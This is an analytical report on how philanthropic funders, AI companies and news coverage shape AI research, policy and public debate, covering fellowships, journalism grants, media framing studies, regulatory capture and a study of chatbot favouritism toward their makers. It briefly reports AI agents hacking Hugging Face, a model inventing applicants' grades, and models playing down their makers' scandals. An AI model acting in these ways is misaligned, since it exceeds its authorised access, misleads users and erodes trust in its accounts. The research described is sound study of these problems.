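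| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Resolution | $160 million | A new organisation for alignment research |
| Coefficient Giving | Redwood Research | Over $70 million in two years | Technical research on controlling AI |
| Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI | $68 million in three years | Data on AI progress and its economics |
| Humanity AI | AI Civics, led by Data & Society | $3 million | Giving communities a voice in how AI is used |
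| Humanity AI | AI Now Institute | $500,000 | Accountability for effects on labour, climate and government |
| Humanity AI | Center for Democracy and Technology | $500,000 | Civil rights advocacy |
| Humanity AI | TechEquity | $500,000 | Holding technology companies accountable for economic harms |

Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient expected to commit in 2026. The gap in political influence is probably smaller, because Coefficient's grants pay for computing power and for salaries that compete with those at AI companies. A laboratory can spend heavily on experiments without communicating with legislators, and advocacy costs much less. Humanity AI's members can also make their own grants. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Omidyar Responsible AI funding* (2023) lists a $30 million programme on generative AI that Omidyar Network began in 2023.

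The two groups overlap a little. Both fund journalism about AI, and Coefficient says it supports policy groups that don't share its concern about catastrophe. The Packard Foundation, a member of Humanity AI, gave $75,000 in 2024 to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, according to tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Horizon is better known for its ties to Open Philanthropy.

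### Fellows in Congress

Horizon pays technology specialists, called fellows, to work temporarily in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. A 1970 law lets non-profits do this. Open Philanthropy gave about $2.9 million to start the programme in 2022, and Good Ventures, another foundation run by Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million in 2023.

Politico found that Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation in 2023 each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

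Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that this network would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Raji also thought licences would protect the few companies able to meet the requirements. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said that Congress has so little patience for technology that it may act only once, in which case time spent on extinction would leave less for every other issue. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, objected to the arrangement itself, saying that fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funders have a policy interest.

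Horizon replied that it pursues no policy goals, doesn't screen applicants for belief in long-term risk and doesn't direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows. Several congressional offices said that senior staff supervise the fellows and that the senators make the decisions. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, argued that Congress needs its own technical experts so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower it.

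The evidence about screening is mixed. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, a critical article from November 2025, reported that some fellows have since published essays against the apocalyptic arguments. The article counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The programme was also less covert than Lazzaro (2023) suggested in Fortune, since Politico found several of the placements on Horizon's own website.

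These safeguards limit Open Philanthropy's control over the fellows, but they don't resolve Stretton's objection, because a fellow can still help write a bill on a subject the funder cares about. It is unclear whether any fellow has changed a bill. Senator Jim Banks hosted a Horizon fellow and then introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips, a cause popular with effective altruists. Banks's office didn't answer when the Washington Examiner asked if the fellow had helped with the bill. The programme's larger effect may be on careers. Horizon says in its review of 2025, quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, that it helped more than 150 people move into technology policy in three years.

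### Grants for journalism

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays early-career reporters to work in newsrooms such as Bloomberg, Time and the Guardian. Its largest donor is Coefficient. In autumn 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profits that criticised it. One of the groups in the story, the Future of Life Institute, also helps fund Tarbell. Tani (2025) revealed in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI complained privately to NBC, which then added a disclosure to the article.

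OpenAI's allies say newsrooms accept free labour from people with an ideology to promote. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replied that a "strict firewall" separates funding from editorial work and that Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments or angles. He also pointed out that OpenAI hadn't addressed the facts in the story. Crosson's reply is a good defence of the reporter, but NBC should still have told readers about the connection before OpenAI raised it.

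The Guardian had a similar problem with a funder from the other group. In February 2026 it partnered with Omidyar Network to launch a series on AI and work. Omidyar had disclosed two years earlier that it owned nearly 50,000 shares in Anthropic. *The Guardian's Funding Relationship With Liberal Group Omidyar Raises Conflict Of Interest*, an article from the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation, reports that the newspaper mentioned the shares only later. The Guardian, too, said it had a strict firewall.

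A firewall can stop a donor from changing a story, but the donor has already affected how many people cover the subject. NBC took on its Tarbell fellow a month before it announced major layoffs. Funders can also name the topics they want covered. *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026) describes grants of up to $20,000 for six areas, including AI policy, the accountability of leading AI companies, effects on labour, military uses and China. Omidyar Network's *Tech Journalism Fund* gives up to $25,000 and prefers stories on regulation, the people and companies behind AI, work, and children and families. The two lists are surprisingly similar, given how different the funders' concerns are.

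The articles Tarbell's fellows have published don't fit the charge that their donors care only about extinction. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and objected that safety and regulation came up especially often. But its examples included deepfakes, bigoted output, cheating, data centres' energy use, and chatbots that could encourage self-harm or eating disorders. Nearly all of these are present harms. The review gave no counts and didn't compare the fellows with other reporters at the same outlets, so it's weak evidence that the money changed the coverage.

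Transformer, a publication that belongs to Tarbell and gets most of its money from Coefficient, has stricter rules than most. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* bars funders from choosing or reviewing stories, requires disclosure when it covers them and forbids staff to own shares in the companies they write about. The document also says that Transformer covers AI on the view that radically powerful systems may be near and may be dangerous, so readers at least know how it decides what is important.

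### Funders with a stake in AI companies

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. By 2025 the stake had reportedly grown to about $500 million, and he transferred it to charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI a $30 million grant for safety work in 2017, and received no shares in exchange. In 2023 one of Open Philanthropy's senior officers sat on Anthropic's board, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president. Jaan Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic. He finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large supporter of work on catastrophic risk.

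Omidyar Network's shares in Anthropic mean that both groups of funders have included an investor in the company. Humanity AI's announcement lists grants but not its members' investments, so it doesn't show whether the Ford or MacArthur endowments hold shares in AI companies.

Once the shares belong to a charity, Moskovitz can't profit from them personally, but a higher share price would still pay for more of the charity's grants. This problem will probably grow. In September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were planning to sell shares to the public, and all seven of Anthropic's co-founders had promised to give away 80% of their wealth, as Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger,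 said he thought the two listings could produce roughly $40 billion a year in new giving. He said Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," but many expect it to handle a good part of the money.

TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that if AI shares pay for independent scrutiny of AI companies, a crash would cut the budget for that scrutiny just when it might be most needed. So far, however, most of Coefficient's money has come from Facebook.

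### Whether grants come before attention

Some foundation grants came before the public attention, as we would expect if foundations set the agenda. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to set up Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which opened in 2019 and later sent experts to testify before Congress. In late 2022 it gave $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, which organised a widely reported statement about the "risk of extinction from AI" in May 2023. Berger recalls that people found the foundation's interest in AI safety "really weird" ten years ago.

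But most of the money came after AI was in the news. Coefficient Giving attributes its sixfold increase since 2024 partly to rapid progress in AI and AI companies' growing revenue. Omidyar Network's $30 million programme began the year after ChatGPT's release. Humanity AI's announcement cites a survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI.

Even the early grants don't prove that the foundation caused the attention, because it may have correctly predicted that attention would grow. Funding a cause also doesn't always bring it political attention. Coefficient also supports the welfare of farmed shrimp, which has not become a major concern in Congress.

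Early grants may matter more for who is available to explain an event than for whether it makes the news. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and OpenAI asked Redwood Research to help investigate. Coefficient had given Redwood $36 million the previous November, so it had funded specialists before what Kingdon calls a policy window opened. The hack would have been news anyway, but Berger told Smith that such expertise "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

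It also matters whether grantees can disagree with their funders. In June 2025 Open Philanthropy gave $1 million to The Argument, a centre-left publication, for journalism about economic growth and progress. The Argument later ran an article titled "We need to be able to sue AI companies". Liability could cost Anthropic a lot of money, so the article counts against the idea that funders with a stake in the company keep the subject out of public discussion. But it would show a grantee defying its funder only if Open Philanthropy opposed liability, and nothing suggests that it did. Tallinn lists liability laws among the measures he wants to support.

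The Horizon fellows who reject apocalyptic arguments are a better example of dissent. RAND's chief executive and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark also openly disagreed over licences in 2023, when the former recommended them to Congress and Clark opposed them. A few examples can't show how much dissent funders tolerate. How often funders renew grants to their public critics would be better evidence.

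### The divide between safety and ethics research

AI safety researchers mostly study how to keep powerful systems under control, while AI ethics researchers study fairness, accountability and current harms to people. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured how often the two groups work together. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these 6,442 papers, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both.

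Roytburg and Miller mapped which authors had written papers together and found that about 83% of the links joined authors in the same category. Only 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. When they removed the 200 best-connected authors, the share of links within a category rose to almost 90%.

The divide is less complete than it appears from these numbers. The map excluded authors with only one paper, and 51% of the 4,564 who remained had used keywords from both fields. The numbers of safety and ethics papers were also nearly equal, which is evidence against the idea that richer funders had crowded ethics out of the conferences. However, the sample included conferences devoted to ethics, and Coefficient's largest increases came at the end of the period or after it.

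Roytburg and Miller didn't examine who paid for the papers, so the divide could have other causes, such as training. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Those with technical backgrounds tended to value research with human participants less and to collaborate less across disciplines. Most of the researchers in the study were recruited through a conference that deliberately brings the two fields together, so more typical researchers may be further apart.

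The researchers still named shortages of time, funding and access to participants as the main obstacles to studying people. In the painkiller case, an engineer can test a chatbot on a thousand questions about doses quite cheaply, but following the patients who took its advice would require a hospital, clinicians and several years. A safety funder might pay for the test and an ethics funder for interviews with injured patients. Unless one of them also pays the engineer and the clinicians to work together, nobody may find out which of the chatbot's errors put people in hospital.

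## Whose claims reach the public through news and chatbots

Few people read safety papers or think-tank reports. Most people learn about AI from the news or, increasingly, by asking a chatbot. AI companies try to influence the news, and they build the chatbots.

### From announcement to article

Suppose the company in the painkiller case releases a new version of its chatbot that makes fewer mistakes on medical questions. The day before, it emails reporters a press release with a chart of test results and offers interviews with the chief executive. That gives a reporter a story for the next morning. Nothing similar prompts a story about the patient who ended up in hospital, unless the family files a lawsuit or contacts a newspaper.

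The reporter needs people to quote, and the company's chief executive and one of its engineers are available, so the article introduces both as experts. For balance, the reporter also calls a patients' group, whose spokesperson says the company should compensate people hurt by its advice. That view gets one sentence near the end, after the words "critics warn". Nobody has lied, and the article does mention compensation, but by then readers have been told that the problem is inaccuracy and that the company has just reduced it, so the product itself seems to be the remedy.

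*Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, a checklist drawn from more than 50 articles in major publications, lists several of these habits, including repeating public relations statements uncritically and playing down a tool's limitations. It also lists attributing agency to software. If a reporter writes that the chatbot "decided" on a dose, readers are less likely to ask who at the company decided to let it recommend doses. The checklist doesn't measure how common these habits are.

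### Events and sources

The usual baseline is *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study by Brennen, Nielsen and colleagues that covered six mainstream British news outlets over eight months. Nearly 60% of the articles focused on new industry products, announcements or initiatives. The products ranged from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots. Elon Musk came up in 12% of articles. Journalists and commentators rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem a product was supposed to solve.

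The study's 33% figure for industry sources has been reported in two ways. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, which published the research, announced in *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* that 33% of articles were based on industry sources. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen wrote that 33% of the unique sources came from industry. Nielsen's version is probably right, since the study's own summary also counts sources. The share of sources and the share of articles can be very different. If every article quoted one executive, one professor and one minister, industry would supply a third of the sources but appear in all of the articles.

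In the British study, industry supplied nearly twice as many sources as academia and six times as many as government. *Concentrated, Corporate, and Camouflaged*, an Indonesian study modelled on it, found a stronger tilt toward industry at five news sites between January and June 2024. Of 1,025 sources in 777 articles, 55.6% came from business, 16.4% from government and 13% from academia. More than half of the articles were about the AI industry itself, and only 16.2% were about misuse and regulation. The two studies differ in country, period and type of outlet, so comparing them doesn't establish whether industry's share has grown.

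*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) analyses articles from a quality newspaper and a tabloid in each of four countries (the US, the UK, Germany and Switzerland). The articles date from November 2020 to November 2022, ending two weeks before ChatGPT's release. Eleven trained coders looked for interpretations of AI, or frames, and recorded who put each one forward. They found at least one frame in 1,588 articles.

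Journalists supplied 62.6% of the frames, business people 13.4%, scientists 11.5%, experts from outside science 6.3% and politicians 3.2%. Excluding journalists, business accounts for about 36% of the remaining frames and science for about 31%. The business share is close to the British figure from 2018, but a tally of quotations would have missed most of the framing in these newspapers. Neither such a tally nor the coding by Zai and colleagues shows whether reporters were passing on a company's account in their own words or contradicting it.

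The high share for scientists may overstate the role of independent expertise. Zai and colleagues suspect that most of these scientists were computer scientists, who may stress technical questions over social ones. Reporters may also rely on a small circle of academics. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* examined news mentions of the 150 most cited academic AI experts in both the UK and the US, and found that very few of them got most of the attention. Abdalla and Abdalla showed that many AI professors have also taken company money, so a scientific source isn't always independent of industry.

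### Experts and outside experts

According to two often-quoted figures, 67% of the people the New York Times quotes on AI work for technology companies and 6% come from civil society, meaning campaign groups and other non-profits. Hanna Barakat of The Maybe, a public-interest firm that studies the politics of technology, produced both figures in a content analysis of articles from January to March 2024.

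Barakat's best-known account, *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), omits the 6% figure. It gives industry's 67% share of the people quoted, then says that 61% of the people mentioned worked in the industry, against "only 3.5%, respectively," from civil society. The word "respectively" is left over from a sentence with two numbers. The original report, *Selective Perspectives*, says that civil society accounted for 6% of the people quoted and 3.5% of those mentioned. Comparing 67% with 3.5% therefore mixes quotations with mentions.

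Barakat also examined how the newspaper described its sources. In articles about what a technology could do, the "experts" were typically company insiders. One article described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert". The newspaper tended to present people from universities and civil society as sceptics, whatever they had said, and sometimes did not name them. It reported in one article that "civil society groups and academics warn" that competition with China could hurt efforts to regulate AI, without identifying any of them.

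Labels like these can affect which remedies sound reasonable. Calling the engineer an expert and the patients' group a critic can make better software sound like a solution and compensation sound like a complaint. But "outside expert" can also be a compliment, because it means the professor doesn't work for the company. Barakat gives examples of the labels but doesn't count them, and no experiment here shows how readers respond to them.

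The percentages cover only one newspaper for three months. Musk sued OpenAI during that period, which alone would have put him and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in the news. Quoting a company also doesn't mean endorsing it. A reporter who exposes a company's misconduct will normally ask it to comment, and the reply adds to industry's share.

### Problems and remedies

The way a story frames AI can change what readers think is wrong and who they think should fix it, regardless of who is quoted. In the newspapers that Zai and colleagues studied, the most common frame was progress, at 35.5%, which mostly meant presenting AI as a useful tool. Scientific and technical uncertainty came second at 16%, and economic consequences third at 13.1%. Ethics and morality was the rarest of the study's six frames. A separate public accountability frame covered regulation and responsibility. Politicians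 were especially likely to appear alongside it, but they supplied only about one frame in thirty.

Danish business coverage followed a similar pattern three years later. In *Covering AI in Danish business*, Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026) read 1,189 articles from 2025 and kept the 498 that were really about AI in Danish companies. They classed 47% as positive, 32% as neutral and 21% as negative, based on the headline and subheading. A third were mainly about companies' strategy and market position, and another 19% about the technology and its development.

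The type of outlet made a large difference:

| | Trade publications | National news outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 54% | 38% |
| Negative | 11% | 34% |
| Mainly about strategy and positioning | 39% | 23% |
| Mainly about regulation and responsibility | 6% | 18% |

Local newspapers ran no negative articles. Even the regulation category includes stories that have little to do with the law. Vestergaard and colleagues cite, for example, an article about how the drug company Novo Nordisk regulates its own use of AI. The article is perhaps about accountability, but readers don't learn from it who would owe what to whom if something went wrong.

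Only 27 articles focused mainly on companies that had adopted little or no AI, and 78% of those articles were negative. Yet 58% of Danish companies weren't using AI in 2025, according to the Eurostat figures in the report. A business that sensibly decided against AI would rarely have appeared in the news except as a laggard.

These results are descriptive, and tone was hard to judge. In a first trial on ten articles, all three coders agreed on the tone of only a quarter, so they cut the number of tones from five to three. They also left out press releases and didn't record who was quoted, so the study can't show whether companies supplied the optimism. The report recommends testing companies' promises and hearing from more types of sources, even though Industriens Fond, a Danish industry foundation, supports the programme that produced it.

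For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 31,252 English-language articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find articles that reported a negative effect of AI and to sort the effects into seven kinds of risk. The model identified at least one negative effect in 12,385 articles and none in the other 60% or so. The table shows how many of those 12,385 articles covered each of the four risks for which the paper gives figures in every country. An article could count towards several risks.

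| Risk | Australia | India | Israel | South Africa | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic, social and environmental harm | 34.5% | 28.9% | 25.1% | 44.6% | 36.8% | 37.3% |
| Malicious use | 38.6% | 34.5% | 34.9% | 32.5% | 38.0% | 31.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.5% | 15.5% | 25.9% | 24.2% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Misinformation | 21.9% | 16.4% | 15.4% | 18.9% | 18.4% | 19.5% |

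The least covered category was "human-computer interaction", at 9.3% of articles overall. It includes relying too much on AI, using it unsafely and losing control over one's own decisions, so the painkiller patient probably belongs there. In stories about malicious use, the obvious culprit is a fraudster or a propagandist, and in stories about job losses it may be hard to name a culprit at all. Harm to someone using a product as intended, the kind readers saw least often, raises the question of the maker's responsibility much more directly.

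That pattern is suggestive, but the classification wasn't designed to test it. The categories record the kind of harm but not the remedy, so an article demanding compensation and one recommending better passwords could fall into the same category. GPT-4o also made the most mistakes on human-computer interaction. The researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they identified, partly because of paywalls, so free websites are overrepresented.

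An outlet's politics also affected what it covered. In the American part of the sample, 36.1% of articles from right-wing outlets covered discrimination and toxic content, compared with 24.9% from left-wing ones. Right-wing outlets complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives, while left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour. In Britain in 2018, Brennen and Nielsen found that discrimination was a theme of the left-leaning press. Companies have no obvious interest in either kind of story, which suggests that the preferences of editors and readers also shape coverage.

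### Limits on companies' influence

Some evidence suggests that companies struggle to get journalists to cover what they want. In *Limited corporate influence on social media news*, Yan and Kroon (2025) analysed 199,273 tweets that 295 American corporations and 16 news organisations posted in 2021. They grouped the tweets into topics and found that when corporations tweeted more about a topic on one day, news organisations tweeted slightly less about it on the next.

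A topic's newsworthiness predicted its coverage. News organisations favoured topics that affected many people, caused controversy or had bad consequences. Once Yan and Kroon accounted for newsworthiness, corporate attention made no meaningful difference to coverage.

This is good evidence against the idea that companies can push any topic into the news by talking about it. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the corporations came from all industries and a tweet is a weaker information subsidy than an exclusive interview or early access to a product. Earlier research on press releases did find that companies influenced coverage. The study also covers only which topics get attention, not how journalists present them. An AI company may not need to make its product newsworthy, because millions of people already use it and argue about it, and can concentrate instead on supplying the explanation.

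The tone of news coverage also suggests that companies do not simply control it. Vicsek and colleagues (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, examined 208 articles that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal published in one year. The coverage was mostly cautious and emphasised everyday uses over speculation about the future. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study of the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. That study also found the reporting more critical than people had assumed. Zai and colleagues cite earlier research in which the share of negative coverage rose as AI got more attention.

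Some people in the industry think the press is against them. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, once called AI coverage "sensationalised crap", and Nielsen reports that many technologists complain privately about an obsession with "killer robots". Studies of the coverage don't support these complaints very well. Existential risks came fifth of six categories in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which extends the six-country comparison to 27 countries. Nielsen also cites a review of 30 published studies, most of which found largely positive coverage with an economic slant.

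The choice of newspapers may help explain why these findings differ. The studies that found cautious coverage sampled some of the world's most prestigious newspapers, which can afford specialist reporters. The Danish figures suggest that trade and local outlets are much less critical, so a sample of elite newspapers will make the press as a whole seem more critical than it is. Within the elite newspapers, Vicsek and colleagues found that articles were more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. The vendors may have made those articles more positive, or reporters may not look for a second opinion on minor product news.

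Negative coverage of AI doesn't necessarily raise neglected questions. An article that warns of mass unemployment and quotes three chief executives is critical of AI, but it still lets the industry explain the problem.

### How chatbots treat their makers' scandals

About a quarter of the citations in chatbot answers led to journalism in an analysis reported in The Decoder's *One in four quotes in AI chatbot responses comes from journalism*. Muck Rack, which runs a database for the public relations business, examined 15 million citations from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. Trade publications came up particularly often. If they are as upbeat elsewhere as they are in Denmark, chatbots may be drawing on the less critical part of the press.

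The company that makes a chatbot can also affect its answers directly. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether AI models play down their own makers' controversies. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, mostly from the New York Times and from links on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Some of the 25 prompts asked the model to summarize the story or say whether its author was fair, and others asked whether the user should boycott the company. Other AI models then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on its tone, content and completeness, without being told which model had written it.

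The test measures the gap between a company's models' scores on stories about that company and on stories about its rivals, then compares it with the same gap for everyone else's models. A high score on the company's own stories wouldn't prove bias, because its scandals might be milder or its models might be favorable to every company. In an invented example, a company's models average 3.4 on stories about that company and 3.0 on stories about its rivals, a gap of +0.4. Everyone else's models average 2.8 and 3.0 on the same two groups of stories, a gap of −0.2. The company's models are then 0.6 points more favorable to it than expected. Finke and Casper used a statistical model that makes this kind of adjustment for every story, prompt and judge at once, and registered their method before collecting the answers.

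The result is on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means no favouritism and 1 means the most favourable possible answers about the model's own company and the least favourable about all others. Multiplying by four converts it roughly into points on the judges' scale.

| Company | Estimated favouritism | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
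| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The effect for the first four companies is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, except perhaps for xAI, whose models were about 0.6 points too favorable. For OpenAI the figure is about 0.14 points, which is too small to notice in a single conversation. A slight tilt could still matter, because a company's models have the same conversation with many people.

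One of the most lopsided answers was GPT-5.5's response to a story about an OpenAI model that had invented grades for applicants to medical residencies. It advised the user not to blame OpenAI and to "make it a personal policy change about AI verification". This is the user-error version of the painkiller story, in which the remedy is for people to check more carefully. Finke and Casper picked this answer because it was extreme, so it isn't typical.

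Two checks support the main result. Adjusting for whether a story broke after a model's training data ended barely changed the estimates, and the judges showed no favouritism towards their own makers. Anthropic's models expressed doubt that a story was real in 22% of answers about Anthropic and 9% of answers about other companies. However, two of them were the only models that sometimes told users who had made them and advised scepticism for that reason.

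The test can't show what causes the favouritism. A company might train its models to protect its reputation, or it might cause the favouritism by accident, for instance by including its employees' writing in the training data. Finke and Casper also consider whether a model might develop the tendency by itself. As possible evidence of intent, they cite Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave and asks Claude to avoid causing the company reputational harm. But that passage is about harm from Claude's own actions, so it is hardly an instruction to defend Anthropic against bad press. The results for Google, Meta and Alibaba show that favouritism isn't inevitable.

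The sample was also small for two companies, with only about a dozen stories on Alibaba and about 15 on DeepSeek. The researchers used the models through a programming interface, where they may behave differently from the apps that most people use, and some models may have recognised that they were being tested. The newest model from each of the four companies showed the least favouritism, but OpenAI's improved on GPT-4o by only 0.001 and xAI's tied with another model.

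Every prompt also gave the model a scandal to discuss. When someone asks a chatbot about the biggest problems with AI without specifying a scandal, the answer may leave out those involving the chatbot's maker. To find out, researchers would have to ask open questions like that one and count how often each company's scandals come up.

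## How companies influence which AI questions governments take up

An AI company can reach a government without going through professors or reporters. It can meet officials, answer a public consultation, send an executive to testify or give money to candidates. Much of this happens in private, so researchers have interviewed people who see it firsthand and searched public records such as news reports, written submissions and hearing transcripts.

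### What counts as capture

Critics of the industry often say that it has "captured" AI policy. Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as requiring both a policy outcome against the public interest and industry influence that produced it. Suppose a regulator drops a planned rule on medical advice from chatbots after the companies that make them lobby against it. If the lobbying persuaded the regulator, and the rule would have protected patients at a reasonable cost, this is capture. If the lobbying worked but the rule would have blocked useful products without making anyone safer, the companies had influence but didn't capture the regulator. If the regulator dropped the rule because it had no staff to enforce it, this isn't capture either, even though patients may be worse off, because the companies didn't cause the decision.

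Real cases are harder to judge. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, they got 14 different goals.

The researchers carried out 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with academics, a current and a former congressional staffer, and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They didn't approach anyone then working for a company developing general-purpose AI models. The experts named agenda-setting as an important form of industry influence in 15 of the 17 interviews, ahead of lobbying and other direct advocacy (13), influence on academics (10) and control of information (9).

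Some of them described how companies steer discussion. One said companies keep attention on generating text and images, and when someone raises police, military or surveillance uses of the same models, the companies reply that those uses have nothing to do with them. Another said companies prefer to argue about technical details because they have more data than anyone else and outsiders end up arguing on the companies' terms. In the painkiller case, a meeting about how to measure errors in medical answers could easily end before anyone mentioned compensation.

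Companies can also influence policy by writing their own rules before governments do. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for adding safeguards as its models become more capable. Several companies also made voluntary commitments to the White House that year. Some experts worried that such documents would become the starting point for regulation. Wei and colleagues point out that this isn't necessarily bad, since self-regulation can be beneficial.

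Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. In the classic theory of capture, large companies instead seek strict rules that keep out smaller competitors. Deborah Raji worried that licences for advanced AI would have this effect. Companies using AI policy against competitors came up in only three of the interviews.

The figure of 15 out of 17 is weak evidence that companies succeed in setting the agenda. The interviewer showed the experts a table of possible mechanisms, including agenda-setting, and asked which mattered most. Some might not have thought of agenda-setting without the table. The researchers found their experts through lists, searches and referrals, so people who already worried about industry influence may have been more likely to take part. Many of the experts also compete with companies for officials' attention and may be quick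 to blame lobbying when their own proposals fail. Most importantly, an expert who watches a company present its views to a senator's staff can't see what the senator would have done otherwise.

Most of the experts didn't believe that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Their interviews are more useful for showing researchers where to look, because insiders hear about dinners and private briefings that leave no public record.

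### Counting influence in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched news reports for examples of industry influence. They listed 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, avoidance of the law, and influence on knowledge and public debate. Then they read 100 articles and found 249 instances of these mechanisms.

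They also recorded the arguments that appeared alongside them. The most common, found in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15, followed by appeals to the national interest, such as warnings about losing an "AI race", and to competitiveness. These arguments can keep a question off the agenda because they apply to almost any rule. An official who accepts that regulation itself is the problem has no reason to ask what a particular rule would do for an injured user.

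The totals depend heavily on judgment. Two people read each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles. For another 44 they had at least one mechanism in common, and for 35 they had none. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. For instance, one reader saw economic coercion of the German government in a partnership between Mistral, a French AI company, and Helsing, a German defence start-up, but the other did not, so they removed the label. Discussion can fix careless mistakes, but the readers agreed so little at first that two others might have reached a very different total.

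The choice of articles matters even more. The researchers drew 25 articles from a collection that colleagues had shared in a private forum and 75 from Reuters. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles and 3% of the Reuters articles. The Reuters sample was also selective. All of its articles dated from around the time of three international AI summits and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, and the researchers kept only those with at least one of 17 terms in the headline. Ten of those terms were "Musk", "CEO" or the names of technology companies, so the selection favoured articles about companies.

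Some of the 27 mechanisms aren't influence over policy. A company can ignore a privacy law, for example, without changing any official's mind. Another mechanism, "government adopting industry framing", is hard to identify from news articles, which rarely show whether an official who promises to cut red tape got the idea from a lobbyist or had believed in it for thirty years.

Birhane and colleagues say they don't measure how much capture occurs, but they urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency, which goes well beyond what 100 articles can support. The lead author's laboratory receives money from the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Group, which concentrate on present harms. The list of mechanisms is still useful because it gives other researchers something specific to check for.

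### What companies asked for in 2025

In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to write a national AI Action Plan, and in February the White House asked the public what should be in it. Companies, campaigners and private citizens answered the same request within the same few weeks, so their priorities are easier to compare than usual. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, to sort all 10,068 published comments by sender and outlook. They also read 45 closely.

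| Group | Comments | Who it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Big Tech | 16 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but also firms such as Uber and Lockheed Martin |
| Small Tech | 249 | Other technology companies and venture capital firms |
| "Civil society" | 9,318 | Individuals, non-profits, universities, governments, all trade associations and large companies outside technology |
| Discarded | 485 | Comments that the model judged unserious, off-topic or too vague |

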